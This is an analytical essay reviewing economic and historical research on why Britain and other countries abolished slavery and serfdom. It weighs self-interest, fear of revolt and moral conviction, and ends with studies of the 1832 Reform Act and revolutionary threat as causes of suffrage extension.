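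Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield told Parliament that they wanted the slave trade to end even though they expected to sell less to Africa as a result. In 1806 the voters of Liverpool, the main slaving port, replaced a well-known defender of the West India planters with a candidate who favoured abolition.

Parliament also kept paying for anti-slavery patrols after the costs had become obvious. The navy had fewer than ten ships on patrol off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. Critics tried to withdraw them in 1850 and failed. Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor in members' support for keeping them, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). National prestige also mattered, since by 1850 some members argued that Britain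 would look weak if it gave up.

### Who paid the slave owners

The £20 million that Parliament paid slave owners in compensation came to about 5% of a year's national income. Britain already had a national debt of £800 million, and the government expected to raise all taxes by 4% for ten years to cover the payment. Most abolitionists opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could own a person. Working-class radicals objected to being taxed for the benefit of rich planters. Kaufmann and Pape think Parliament approved it because most members came from the upper classes and did not want a precedent for taking property without payment.

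Britons also paid through duties that protected colonial sugar, which cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. The total was at least £55 million over eleven years, nearly three times the compensation. Former slaves bore part of the burden too, working for years as unpaid apprentices. Abolitionists campaigning to end apprenticeship early argued that the country had paid £20 million for emancipation and slavery was still going on. In March 1838 a Commons motion to free the apprentices at once failed, but it received 215 of 484 votes even though both party leaders opposed it. The government gave in after another round of petitions.

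But many of the taxpayers who paid these costs had petitioned for emancipation, and they did not withdraw their support when they learned the price.

### Manufacturers and the antislavery movement

Figueroa and Fouka offer an explanation that needs both interest and conviction. In their model, a group joins the movement when

v > y + c/d

Here v is how much the group values ending slavery, y is the income it would lose, c is the cost of taking part, and d is how much its support raises the chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 10, y is 2 and d is 0.1. If taking part costs 1, the right side is 12, which is more than v, so the group stays out. If it costs 0.5, the right side is 7, which is less than v, so the group joins.

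Joining becomes easier as more people take part. Quakers joined first because their v was so high. Manufacturers followed after industry gave them more money and influence, which raised their d, and they had little income from slavery to lose. Their joining then made it easier for other middle-class people to follow.

To test this, they used the coal deposits and old water mills to estimate each parish's industrial growth year by year. They multiplied the share of a parish that lay over coal by the amount of coal the whole country burned each year, because parishes with coal should have industrialised more than those without it as national consumption rose. They did the same with the mills and national industrial output. They then compared each parish with itself across the fourteen years when campaigners petitioned, and allowed for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

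Over the period, petitions grew about 19% more in parishes with the most coal than in parishes with none, and 21% more in parishes with ten old mills than in parishes with none. The average parish sent only about one petition every ten years during this period, so these differences amount to few petitions. When the comparison also allows for location and terrain, the coal effect shrinks by a third and the mill effect by a fifth, but both remain clearly above zero.

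Places with medieval mills may have differed in other ways, such as having always been richer. Figueroa and Fouka therefore also used the combination of river flow and steep ground to predict where mills would stand. The estimated effect of industrialisation was about twenty times as large with this method. They suggest this is because industry changed most in places where terrain decided whether a mill was built. That is possible, but such a large jump is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

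Industrialising parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities. They did not petition more in favour of slavery, so they were not signing more petitions of every kind. Newspapers in industrial districts printed more articles attacking slavery on religious or humanitarian grounds, and fewer about slaves as property.

About 8% of Manchester's manufacturers signed a surviving petition from 1806, compared with 0.5% of the town's textile workers. Manufacturers also tended to sign early, but organisers may have wanted respected names at the top, so early signatures could reflect status more than zeal.

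### How members voted and what they had to lose

The votes of 1833 show the same pattern inside Parliament. Figueroa and Fouka count a member as antislavery if he voted at least once for a shorter apprenticeship and low compensation, which 37.5% of members did. Manufacturers were 36 percentage points more likely to be antislavery than other members. After allowing for party, religion, education, slave ownership and constituency, the gap was 27 points, but the sample included only 25 manufacturers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 44. Members with ties to slave ownership were 21 points less likely to be antislavery.

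One manufacturer, or 4% of the group, had plantation ties, compared with just under 10% of all other members. The difference could be due to chance. Most members of Parliament, like the manufacturers, had little to lose, so the lack of direct ties cannot explain most of the gap between how manufacturers and other members voted.

Manufacturers might instead have hoped to gain from abolition, as Williams thought. But members' views on free trade had little effect on their votes, although manufacturers were three times as likely as other members to support it. Textile mill owners voted much like other manufacturers, even though their industry depended on cotton that American slaves picked. In 1806–7, by contrast, the only manufacturer who spoke in favour of the slave trade was a cotton spinner, Sir Robert Peel, who thought the trade was vital to his industry.

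The remaining explanation is values. The study scores nearly 7,800 parliamentary speeches from 1833 and 1834 by counting words about harm and fairness (labeled universalist) and subtracting words about loyalty and authority (labeled communal). Universalism here means caring about strangers nearly as much as about one's own group. It does not mean being kinder overall, and some abolitionist manufacturers ran harsh factories. Manufacturers in Parliament scored higher than other members even in debates unrelated to slavery, while members with aristocratic titles scored lower. Slave owners scored about the same as everyone else, so members did not simply adopt whatever values suited their income.

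The speeches are weaker evidence than the votes. The recorded characteristics of members, including occupation and party, explain only about 0.2% of the variation in scores. Among speeches in the same debate, the manufacturers' lead is too small to rule out chance. Their most distinctive words included "ruin", "suffer" and "protect", which a mill owner might also use when complaining about tariffs. Figueroa and Fouka say they cannot explain why manufacturers held these values, though more of the manufacturers were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) and far fewer had been to Oxford or Cambridge.

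### Fear of revolt in Jamaica and at home

In 1832, after the Jamaican rising, Buxton told the Commons that there would be civil war in the colonies unless Parliament abolished slavery. He said that both the people of England and Heaven would side with the slaves. Abolitionists also liked to quote Thomas Jefferson, who trembled for his country when he remembered that God was just. Like Buxton's speech of 1823, these warnings are better evidence of the arguments abolitionists expected to work on other people than of their own motives.

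The government's behaviour is a better guide to how frightened ministers were. More than a year after the rising, they still had not set a date for introducing an emancipation bill. Viscount Althorp, who led the government side in the Commons, agreed to set one only after Buxton threatened in April 1833 to bring in his own motion. The struggle over electoral reform explains much of the delay, but ministers who expected another rising at any moment would probably have needed less pressure to act.

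The planters' response to the rising also affected opinion. Their militias killed hundreds of Black Jamaicans, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. Kaufmann and Pape think this disgusted much of the British public. Many British Dissenters belonged to the same churches as the missionaries and may have felt that the planters were attacking them too. The enslaved rebels could therefore have helped bring about emancipation even if nobody in London was afraid of them. Leon-Ablan's finding that revolts made Caribbean property less valuable suggests another way they could have contributed.

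Fear of revolution at home did more to delay abolition of the slave trade than to bring it about. The Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. After the execution of Louis XVI and the outbreak of war with France, conservatives came to see any reform as a step towards revolution, and bills to end the trade failed six times between 1795 and 1805. Parliament passed abolition in 1806 and 1807, when the danger had receded, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict concessions when the danger was greatest. Pitt, the prime minister, did warn in 1795 that blocking all reform would eventually build up revolutionary anger, so abolition may have been a way to look responsive while conceding little. But his colleagues were slow to act on his warning.

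Figueroa and Fouka find no sign that manufacturers backed emancipation to distract their own workers. By 1833 Britain had seen several years of strikes, riots and burning hayricks, so if distraction had been the motive, manufacturers should have backed emancipation most in the places with the most unrest. MPs from counties with more labour disputes were slightly more likely to cast antislavery votes, but this was true whether or not they were manufacturers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

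### Seats, voters and party advantage

The planters' support in Parliament collapsed with the electoral reform of 1832. Estimates of the committed West India group in the Commons range from 35 to 56 members for the mid-1820s and from 12 to 19 for 1833. About 50 members of the new House still had some tie to slave ownership, so most of them were not part of the group. The group had never been large enough to win a vote alone. It had relied on conservatives who sympathised with fellow landowners or thought an attack on slavery was an attack on property, and many of them lost their seats too.

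The new voters mattered at least as much. Dissenters were about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s, but Kaufmann and Pape estimate that they made up 21% of the electorate after the reform. The largest Dissenting group, the Wesleyan Methodists, usually leaned conservative, but in the early 1830s they voted mainly on slavery. In May 1833 abolitionists sent Parliament more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of eligible voters. Over 300 delegates marched to Downing Street.

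Politicians who wanted to stay in office thus had a selfish reason to support emancipation. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes for each other's projects. The abolitionists would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had nothing to trade, and politicians supported them in the hope of sharing their popularity. That hope made sense only because voters cared about slavery. The pressure seems to have worked through parties and elections more than on individual MPs, because the number of antislavery petitions from a constituency does not predict how its MP voted, although the number of Quaker meeting houses there does.

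Many Dissenters had their own reasons to hate the planters. They saw slavery, the Church of England and aristocratic rule as parts of one corrupt system, which also taxed them for a church they did not attend and barred them from the universities. They feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and some took the loss of the American colonies as a sign that the punishment had begun. Kaufmann and Pape therefore deny that concern for all humanity was the main motive. But people who expect God to punish slavery must already think it wrong. Their fear is self-interest only in a sense that the economic and revolt theories do not use, because it does not depend on whether the plantations make money or the slaves can fight.

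### Why the movement began in the 1780s

None of this explains why there was a movement to support. Many Britons disliked slavery long before 1787 and did nothing about it. Brown thinks this is normal, and compares them to people today who know that meat production is cruel but still eat meat. He is puzzled instead by why a few people acted.

His answer is the American Revolution. While the empire was united, almost everyone with influence benefited from slavery and had reason to keep quiet. When Britons and Americans quarrelled in the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for keeping slaves. Neither side did much about it at first, but politicians could now be blamed for slavery. After the war the issue attracted people with different aims, including Christians who wanted moral reform and others who wanted to restore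 the empire's reputation.

Quakers did much of the organising for abolition. Many had owned slaves. Reformers among them first treated giving up slaves as a test of being a good Quaker, and only later took the cause to outsiders. Brown also points out that hardly any abolitionists asked enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all expected them to go on working after emancipation.

He thinks slavery would not have become a political issue in the same way without the American Revolution. Colonists who rebelled over tea would have been at least as angry if London had told them how to treat their slaves, so British politicians would have had good reason to avoid the subject. Chance also mattered at the start. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, describes a small group of activists in London in the late 1780s and says nobody could have predicted how fast their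 movement would spread.

In the interview discussed earlier, Brown said that abolition was not inevitable, but that he was not calling it unlikely. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, however, he called the changes of the nineteenth century "actually very unlikely", because slavery was still highly profitable and he knew of no slaveholding society that had simply decided it had had enough. He added that ideals alone could not have ended slavery, because abolition also had to seem useful to important people.

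The weaker claim is well supported, but the stronger one is harder to defend, because showing that one event started the movement does not show that nothing else could have. Brown himself says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. Figueroa and Fouka's results suggest that a campaign that began twenty years later would have found more supporters, because industry was still growing. But a later movement would have missed the 1807 vote, and slavery might have been much more entrenched by the time campaigners were ready.

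### What would separate the explanations

Economic interest explains much about who fought abolition and why the owners got compensation, but not why Britain gave up a growing trade in 1807 or accepted losses for decades afterwards. Fear may have helped bring emancipation forward in 1833, but it did more harm than good to the campaign against the slave trade. Conviction explains why the campaign existed and why it kept going when other countries failed to follow. The campaign succeeded only when politics gave a committed minority unusual influence.

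Private letters would help to show whether ministers acted from fear of revolt or for party advantage, especially letters from ministers who had shown little interest in slavery before 1832. If they began to plan for emancipation as soon as they heard about the rising in Jamaica, the rising deserves much of the credit, but if they began only after the election that December, the voters deserve more. Estate prices before 1807 would show whether investors expected the plantations to remain profitable.

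Later votes show how much Britons would pay for their convictions about slavery. In 1846 Parliament opened the British market to Cuban and Brazilian sugar, which increased the demand for slaves there, but in 1850 it refused to withdraw the naval patrols. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that higher sugar prices had cost Britons nearly five times as much as the whole naval, legal and diplomatic effort. Cost was not the only difference between the two votes, because free trade had other attractions in 1846. Still, Britons kept paying for the patrols, which cost each of them very little, and stopped paying the higher sugar prices, which they noticed whenever they bought sugar.

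## How slavery and serfdom ended in other countries

Britain freed its slaves after decades of mass petitioning and without losing a war over it. Governments elsewhere usually ended slavery or serfdom during a war, after a defeat or under pressure from a stronger state, and many had no large antislavery movement at home. Self-interest is therefore easier to find in these cases than in Britain's, though moral conviction sometimes influenced how a government responded to a crisis.

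### Saint-Domingue and France

About half a million enslaved people lived in Saint-Domingue in 1791, more than ten for every white colonist. They revolted that August, and French troops could not defeat them. Brown told 80,000 Hours that such revolts were rare because of terror, since a slave who disobeyed could lose an ear or an arm. The rebels in Saint-Domingue had unusual advantages. Many had fought in African wars before their capture, and the free population was divided over whether people of mixed descent should have equal rights.

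Léger-Félix Sonthonax arrived from France in September 1792 as one of the commissioners sent to enforce those equal rights. Spain and Britain went to war with France a few months later, and both attacked the colony. Macmillan's *Understanding World Societies* describes the commissioners as desperate for troops. They promised freedom to slaves who would fight for France, and by October 1793 they had ended slavery throughout the colony. The Convention in Paris ratified their decision in February 1794.

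Sonthonax also had moral reasons. Nesbitt points out in *Sonthonax's Proclamation* that he had called for immediate abolition in a Paris journal in 1790–91. In his decree of August 1793, translated in Macmillan's *Liberty for All?*, Sonthonax claimed that the commissioners had always meant to prepare gradually for general emancipation. But when he first landed, he had assured the colonists that slavery would stay. He probably wanted abolition all along and dared to declare it only when France needed the rebels.

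The Convention's decree applied to every French colony but took effect only in Saint-Domingue, Guadeloupe and Cayenne. Planters in Martinique had put themselves under British protection, and colonists on the Indian Ocean islands refused to obey. When Britain returned Martinique in 1802, Napoleon kept slavery there and then restored it in Guadeloupe and Cayenne. News from Guadeloupe helped to turn Black generals in Saint-Domingue against the French army they had recently joined, and yellow fever killed much of that army. Saint-Domingue kept its freedom and became Haiti, but in 1825 France sent warships and made it promise to pay a heavy indemnity of 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists.

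France's second emancipation owed more to conviction. After the revolution of February 1848, a few committed opponents of slavery held office in the provisional government. They decreed emancipation in April, before the elected assembly met, because they feared the assembly would delay until it had settled the owners' compensation. The decree freed about 250,000 people. France had never had a mass movement against slavery like Britain's, so a few committed ministers could evidently be enough if they took power at the right moment. But slaves in Martinique revolted in May, and the governor freed them before the decree arrived.

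### The United States

The northern American states came closest to giving up slavery voluntarily. All of them acted against it, through laws or court decisions, between 1780 and 1804. But the states that acted in the 1780s were exactly those whose population was less than 6% Black. New York and New Jersey, which had the lowest rates of slavery among the states that still allowed it, followed later. Most of these laws freed only children born after a certain date, and only once they had worked for their mother's owner into their twenties. The Quakers and others who campaigned for the laws were sincere, but they succeeded where owners had little to lose.

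Georgia's trustees in London banned slavery there in 1735, partly because they wanted a colony of small farmers and partly because nearby Spanish Florida offered freedom to runaways. But the colonists could see how much their neighbours in South Carolina earned from slaves, and by 1751 the trustees had given in and lifted the ban.

Southern slavery was still profitable in 1860. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, used census records to estimate where free and enslaved people worked and how much they produced. They also found that US Army forts paid owners 18% less for a slave than they paid a free man for the same job, and fed the slave as well. Allen and colleagues conclude that owners kept 82% of the value of a slave's work.

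They then simulated an economy in which enslaved people could choose where to live, what work to do and how hard to work. The simulation assumes that, without slavery, free and enslaved workers would behave alike and markets would work efficiently. It has these results:

| Measure | Change after emancipation |
|---|---|
| Slaveholders' profit from slavery | Disappears |
| Welfare of free workers | −0.7% |
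| Welfare of formerly enslaved workers | About +1,200% |
| Southern farm output | −29% |
| Manufacturing output, whole country | +27% |
| National output | +9.1% |

The figure for formerly enslaved workers means that an owner would have had to pay them nearly thirteen times as much to do the same work voluntarily.

Hornbeck and Logan (2025) also find in *One Giant Leap* that the country gained from emancipation, but they think its output fell. They argue that owners counted only r, what a slave's labour cost them, and ignored c, the harm slavery did to the enslaved person, valued in money. Each emancipation therefore produced a gain of c − r, even if the freed person grew less cotton. Since c can't be observed directly, they estimate it using several measures, including the extra wages that freed people demanded for gang labour and the value people place on avoiding a risk of death. Their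 estimates of the total gain range from 4% to 35% of national productivity.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Chicago Booth's *Emancipation May Have Generated the Largest Economic Gains in US History* reports several estimates that southern farm output fell by one third from 1860 to 1880, close to the 29% fall in the simulation. But in the simulation, freed people can move north into better-paid work, which makes up for the loss. Few could do so in the decades after the war, and Allen and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to moving probably reduced the gains.

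Neither study explains why slavery ended, but both make it seem unlikely that southern owners would have given it up to make money. The gains from ending slavery were large enough in principle to buy the owners out, but the enslaved people, who stood to gain most, owned nothing. In 1862 the slave states that had stayed in the Union turned down Lincoln's offer of federal money in return for abolition.

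The North did not go to war to free the slaves. In early 1861 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have permanently protected southern slavery from federal interference, and Lincoln did not object. But the war gave the North a practical reason to support emancipation. Lincoln justified the Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 as a military measure, and about 180,000 Black men later served in the Union army. Archibald McAllister, a Democratic congressman who switched sides to support the Thirteenth Amendment, explained that the Confederacy had to be destroyed because only independence would satisfy it.

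Moral conviction still did much to cause the war. Southern states seceded because a party founded to stop the spread of slavery had won the presidency. Some of its voters were labourers who simply did not want to compete with plantations in the West, but abolitionists had spent thirty years making slavery an issue politicians could not avoid.

### Prussia and Russia

The historian Seymour Drescher observes that most European rulers who freed their serfs did so in response to military defeat or the threat of it. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reforming officials gained influence over the king. They issued an edict in 1807 that ended personal subjection from 1810, but most peasants still owed labour and dues to their lords. Under a law of 1821, peasants could end these duties by paying 25 times the duties' yearly value, in money or land. Some regions completed these settlements quickly,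 while others took until the end of the century.

*Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2024) used these differences to test why lords freed their serfs. It argues that a lord who owned factories or mills needed careful work, which is hard to extract by force. Johann Gottlob Nathusius, a tobacco manufacturer who bought three estates in 1810–11, insisted that his peasants be able to buy their freedom cheaply.

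Their test covers 261 counties. It measures lords' industrial wealth by the number of water mills per person in 1819, because lords owned nearly all the mills. Counties with more mills had freed a larger share of their serfs by 1848, and serfs there paid less for their freedom. The lower price suggests that lords were more willing to let serfs go. If the main cause had been serfs' eagerness to leave for better jobs, serfs should have been willing to pay more.

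All the measures Ashraf and colleagues used together explained about half of the variation between counties in the share of serfs freed. Lords' industrial wealth accounted for 11% of the explained variation, towns that offered serfs other work for 10%, and uprisings and Enlightenment ideas for less than 1% each. Other county characteristics, such as climate and family size, accounted for most of the rest.

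The low figures for uprisings and ideas are weaker evidence against those explanations than they appear. Prussia had hardly any peasant revolts between the reforms and 1848, so the test could not measure their effect. It also measures Enlightenment ideas by the share of noble estates that commoners had bought, which is a poor guide to moral beliefs. The result for mills is also uncertain. Among counties in the same province, the link between mills and the share of serfs freed is too weak to rule out chance, though the link between mills and lower payments remains. Above all, a comparison of counties cannot explain why the government issued the edict of 1807, which applied to all of them.

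In Russia, Tsar Alexander II made the decision to end serfdom. Officials had discussed ending it since the start of the century but did little until Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56. The defeat persuaded the government that serfdom was keeping Russia weak. Alexander also feared revolt. He told the Moscow nobility in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. Some Russian writers condemned serfdom, but censorship and a ban on political organisation prevented a mass movement.

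Russia's 1861 emancipation terms protected the landlords. Serfs gained their personal freedom immediately and without payment, but they had to buy the land they farmed. The state advanced 80% of the price to the landlords, and the peasants were to repay the state over 49 years.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, estimated what Russia gained from ending serfdom in 1861. The share of serfs among rural people ranged from almost none in Arkhangelsk to 83% in Mogilev, so they could test whether provinces with more serfs improved faster after 1861 than their earlier trends predicted. They compared 46 provinces and accounted for changes that affected all of them in a given year. In an average province, the end of serfdom raised the grain harvested per seed sown by 16.5% and industrial output by 48%. Army recruits from serf families born after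 emancipation were 1.35 centimetres taller than those born before it, which suggests that peasants could feed their children better.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya think most serfs had produced less than they could because a lord who saw a bigger harvest could demand more the next year. Emancipation fixed the payments, so peasants could keep whatever extra they produced. Harvests improved only in provinces where lords had been changing their demands. This is a commitment problem like the one Acemoglu and Robinson describe. A lord might have earned more by promising not to raise his demands, but few serfs had reason to believe him.

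These effects of emancipation do not show what caused it, but they count against one economic explanation of its timing. If serfdom was already holding Russia back in 1820, when Alexander I considered reform, its inefficiency cannot explain why the state waited another forty years, but defeat in the Crimean War can.

### Brazil, Cuba and the Ottoman Empire

Brazil took more enslaved Africans than any other country, and it stopped importing them largely because of Britain. In 1850 the Royal Navy seized slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil's parliament passed a law that finally ended the imports. Deaths among the slaves outnumbered births, so without imports their number was bound to fall. A law of 1871 freed children born to enslaved mothers from then on, though owners could keep them working until they were 21. The number of slaves fell from about 1.5 million in 1872 to 720,000 in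 1887.

A popular movement against slavery grew in Brazil's cities in the 1880s. Raftsmen in the northern province of Ceará refused to carry slaves out to ships in 1881, and the province ended slavery in 1884. From 1886 slaves left the coffee estates of São Paulo in large groups, and abolitionists helped them reach the port of Santos. In 1887 army officers asked the princess regent not to use soldiers to hunt runaways. Parliament ended slavery in May 1888 without compensating owners, and only a few members voted against the law.

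By then, planters in São Paulo could hire Italian workers, whose fares the provincial government was paying. About 90,000 immigrants arrived in 1888. But immigration on that scale began only after slaves had started leaving, so the planters seem to have turned to hired labour largely because they could no longer hold the people they owned. In terms of the coercion inequality, the runaways and their allies had raised the cost of guarding. Planters in the older coffee districts near Rio, which attracted few immigrants, resisted abolition to the end. Many of them then abandoned the monarchy, and it fell in 1889.

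Foreign pressure worked less well in Cuba. Spain promised Britain in 1817 that it would stop the slave trade, but Cuban planters went on buying Africans until the 1860s. In 1868 Cuban rebels began a war for independence and offered freedom to slaves who joined them. Spain risked losing the colony if it defended slavery. It freed newborn children and the elderly in 1870, and the peace treaty of 1878 freed slaves who had fought for the rebels. Other slaves then refused to work unless they were also freed. Antislavery campaigners in Spain had also gained influence as the country allowed more freedom of speech. Slavery in Cuba ended in 1886, after six years in which former owners kept control over the people they had owned.

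Outside pressure was the main reason the Ottoman Empire acted against slavery. The sultan banned the trade in enslaved Africans in 1857, after repeated British requests and a war in which Britain had fought on his side. He exempted the Hejaz, the region around Mecca, where rumours of a ban had already caused an uprising. Slavery itself stayed legal, and the remaining political support for it weakened only after the Young Turks, a movement for constitutional government, took power in 1908.

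### How many separate tests?

The table sets these cases side by side.

| Place and date | Who decided | Gain or loss to them | Force present | Antislavery movement | Britain's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern US, 1780–1804 | State legislatures and courts | Little to lose | Recent war of independence | Strong among Quakers | Small |
| Saint-Domingue, 1793–94 | Rebels, then French officials | France hoped to keep the colony | Revolt and invasion | Small in France | Invader |
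| Prussia, from 1807 | King and officials | A stronger state; lords received payment | Defeat by Napoleon | No mass movement | Small |
| French colonies, 1848 | Provisional government | Ministers lost little; owners received payment | Revolution; revolt in Martinique | Small, but in office | Example and pressure |
| Russia, 1861 | Tsar | A stronger state; landlords received payment | Defeat in Crimea; fear of revolt | No mass movement | Enemy in the war |
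| Southern US, 1863–65 | Lincoln, Congress and the states | The North gained soldiers; owners lost their slaves | Civil war | Strong in the North only | Example |
| Cuba, 1870–86 | Spanish government | Spain hoped to keep the colony | War for independence | Growing in Spain | Pressure on the slave trade |
| Brazil, 1888 | Parliament and regent | Owners lost their slaves unpaid | Mass flight | Large | Ended imports by force |
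| Ottoman Empire, from 1857 | Sultan, later the Young Turks | British goodwill | Foreign naval power | Weak | Main source of pressure |

Some of these societies influenced others, so the nine cases are not separate tests (anthropologists call this Galton's problem). Britain directly helped to end the slave trade to Brazil, Cuba and the Ottoman Empire. In Brazil and Cuba, this made later emancipation more likely, because planters could no longer replace slaves who died. If British abolition came mainly from conviction, much of the progress in those places depended on conviction too, even though the governments there gave way out of self-interest.

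Events outside Britain also linked these cases. Napoleon's wars affected both Saint-Domingue and Prussia, and the defeat of the Confederacy left Cuba and Brazil as the last large slave societies in the Americas. The northern United States, Saint-Domingue, Prussia and Russia depended least on British antislavery. In Saint-Domingue, Prussia and Russia, the government acted only after a revolt or a military defeat. In the northern United States, moral conviction succeeded where slavery was a small part of the economy. Four cases are too few to show which cause usually mattered most, but they give little support to the idea that slaveholding elites tend to change their minds on their own.

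### The return of forced labour

Germany and Russia both brought back forced labour on a huge scale within a few generations of freeing their serfs. Germany joined an international convention against slavery in 1929, but by August 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working there, most of them under compulsion. They made up about a quarter of the workforce. In the Soviet Union, about 18 million people passed through the camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953.

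Both governments had economic reasons to use forced labour. Germany needed to replace the millions of workers it had sent to the front. The Soviet Union wanted timber and gold from places so cold and remote that free workers would have demanded very high wages, and high wages are one of the conditions that make coercion attractive. Industrialization therefore did not reliably prevent forced labour. Each government had also crushed the independent parties, unions and newspapers that might have resisted.

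But economic need does not explain who suffered or how. Germany captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941 and let about two million of them die by early 1942, mostly of hunger and disease, before its leaders decided they needed the labour. Because of its racial ideology, the regime placed less value on keeping these prisoners alive than a purely economic calculation would suggest.

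Foreign armies ended the German system of forced labor. The Soviet camps began to empty within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953. His successors knew that the camps were expensive and unproductive, and they released over a million prisoners. Restrictions on peasants lasted longer. The government had introduced internal passports in 1932 and withheld them from most peasants on collective farms, who needed permission to leave. Most were not entitled to a passport until the mid-1970s, more than a century after the tsar freed the serfs.

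## Why elites extended the vote

Emancipation gave people control over their own labour but rarely any say in government. Russia's peasants could not vote for a national parliament until 1906, and many of the Britons who petitioned against slavery in 1833 had no vote. Extending the vote is also riskier for an elite than freeing slaves in a distant colony, because new voters can tax the elite and replace it.

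Acemoglu and Robinson think elites took this risk to prevent revolt. Unrest came before many reforms, but that alone is weak evidence, since the same hardships or ideas may have caused both. A better test is whether the people who decided whether to reform acted differently when they had more reason to fear revolt.

### The Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832 at most 3% of English people could vote. Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own, while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. The Reform Act moved seats from such places to the counties and the growing industrial towns. It gave the vote to townsmen who occupied property worth £10 a year and to more tenant farmers in the counties. Afterwards 4% to 6% of English people could vote, but most working men still could not.

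The bill nearly failed several times. In March 1831 it passed its second reading in the Commons by 302 votes to 301. Grey then asked for an election, which gave him a solid majority, but the Lords rejected the bill that autumn. He resigned in May 1832, and protests followed in the Midlands and the North. The king then promised to create new peers if Grey needed them, and the Lords gave way rather than lose their Tory majority.

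Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, ask whether fear decided the election of 1831. From August 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England had burned hayricks, smashed threshing machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Most were angry about wages and unemployment rather than Parliament, so the riots did not simply break out wherever people already wanted reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and a few Radicals, who supported the reform bill. They allowed for how each constituency had voted before.

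Each extra riot nearby raised the Whig share by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the riots would explain about 4.5 of the 13.7 points the Whigs gained between 1830 and 1831. (Aidt and Franck say "about half", which is more than their figures support.) Riots more than 50 km away made no clear difference. The places where riots later broke out had not favoured the Whigs in 1830.

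The riots started near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads, so Aidt and Franck also used the walking time from Sevenoaks to predict where riots would happen. This method gives an effect about five times as large, which would mean the riots raised the Whig share by 24 points. Without the riots, the Whigs would then have lost seats in an election that was practically a referendum on a popular bill. Such a loss is hard to believe, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

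The study's main weakness is that it measures riots, not fear. A farmer who had seen a neighbour's barn burn might have voted Whig because he feared a revolution, because he noticed how desperate the labourers were, or because he admired the Whig government for crushing the riots. Aidt and Franck allowed for how harshly courts punished rioters in each county, and the effect of the riots remained, but they cannot separate fear from sympathy in the same way.

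The labourers who rioted also gained nothing from the Act, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the vote goes to the people who threaten revolt. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters wanted to satisfy middle-class reformers who might otherwise have led the labourers in a revolution. The riots also do not explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. They had favoured it for years, partly on principle and partly because they expected new voters with property to support aristocratic government.

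### How members of Parliament voted

Aidt and Franck also studied the March 1831 Commons vote on the Reform Bill, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019). They could test several motives at once because party discipline was loose. Of the English members, 37 Tories voted for the bill and eight Whigs voted against it. Another Tory, James Willoughby Gordon, stayed away because he felt that a senior officer could not vote against the king's government. He lost his seat for disobeying the patron who controlled it.

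Aidt and Franck compared each member's vote with the protests in his county and the petitions from his constituency since 1828, allowing for his party. The table converts their estimates into the effect of a typical difference between constituencies (one standard deviation).

| Influence on the member | Typical difference | Change in the chance of a yes vote, tested alone | Tested together with the others |
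|---|---|---|---|
| Violent protest in towns | 4,100 people | +10 points | +2 points, could be chance |
| Violent protest in the countryside | 2,100 people | −4 points, could be chance | −4 points, could be chance |
| Peaceful protest for reform | 21,200 people | +5 points | +4 points |
| Petitions for reform, minus those against | 2.8 petitions | +8 points | +7 points |

Violence in towns seems important until the comparison includes peaceful protest. The effects of petitions and peaceful protest hardly change when the factors are tested together, but they remain uncertain because they then meet only a lenient standard of statistical significance. Members also read in the London newspapers about riots elsewhere, so these estimates may miss a fear that all members shared.

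Some members also voted for their own advantage. The bill gave the counties more seats and gave votes to tenants whom landlords could influence. County members were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other members. But members whose constituencies the bill would abolish had the most obvious personal reason to oppose it, and they were not clearly more likely to do so than others in their party.

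The two studies are compatible. Many MPs spent the winter in London, far from the burning hayricks, while the voters of 1831 lived among them. Fear may therefore have influenced the election more than the Commons vote before it. Investors also seem to have feared revolution. In *How Did Britain Democratize?*, Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015) found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the Act and fell soon after it passed. If investors had been more afraid of reform than of revolution, the rate should have stayed high.

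### Revolutions abroad and unrest in Russia

A single country's reform could be unusual, but Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied European countries from 1820 to 1938. They used revolutions in neighbouring countries as a sign of how threatened an elite felt. This has an advantage over counting riots at home, because a government's plans for reform can cause protests in its own country but seldom cause a revolution in a neighbouring one.

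In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a summary of this research, Aidt, Leon and colleagues put the odds of suffrage reform about 75% higher in countries next to a revolution. A 5% chance of reform in a given year would rise to about 8%. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led to reform.

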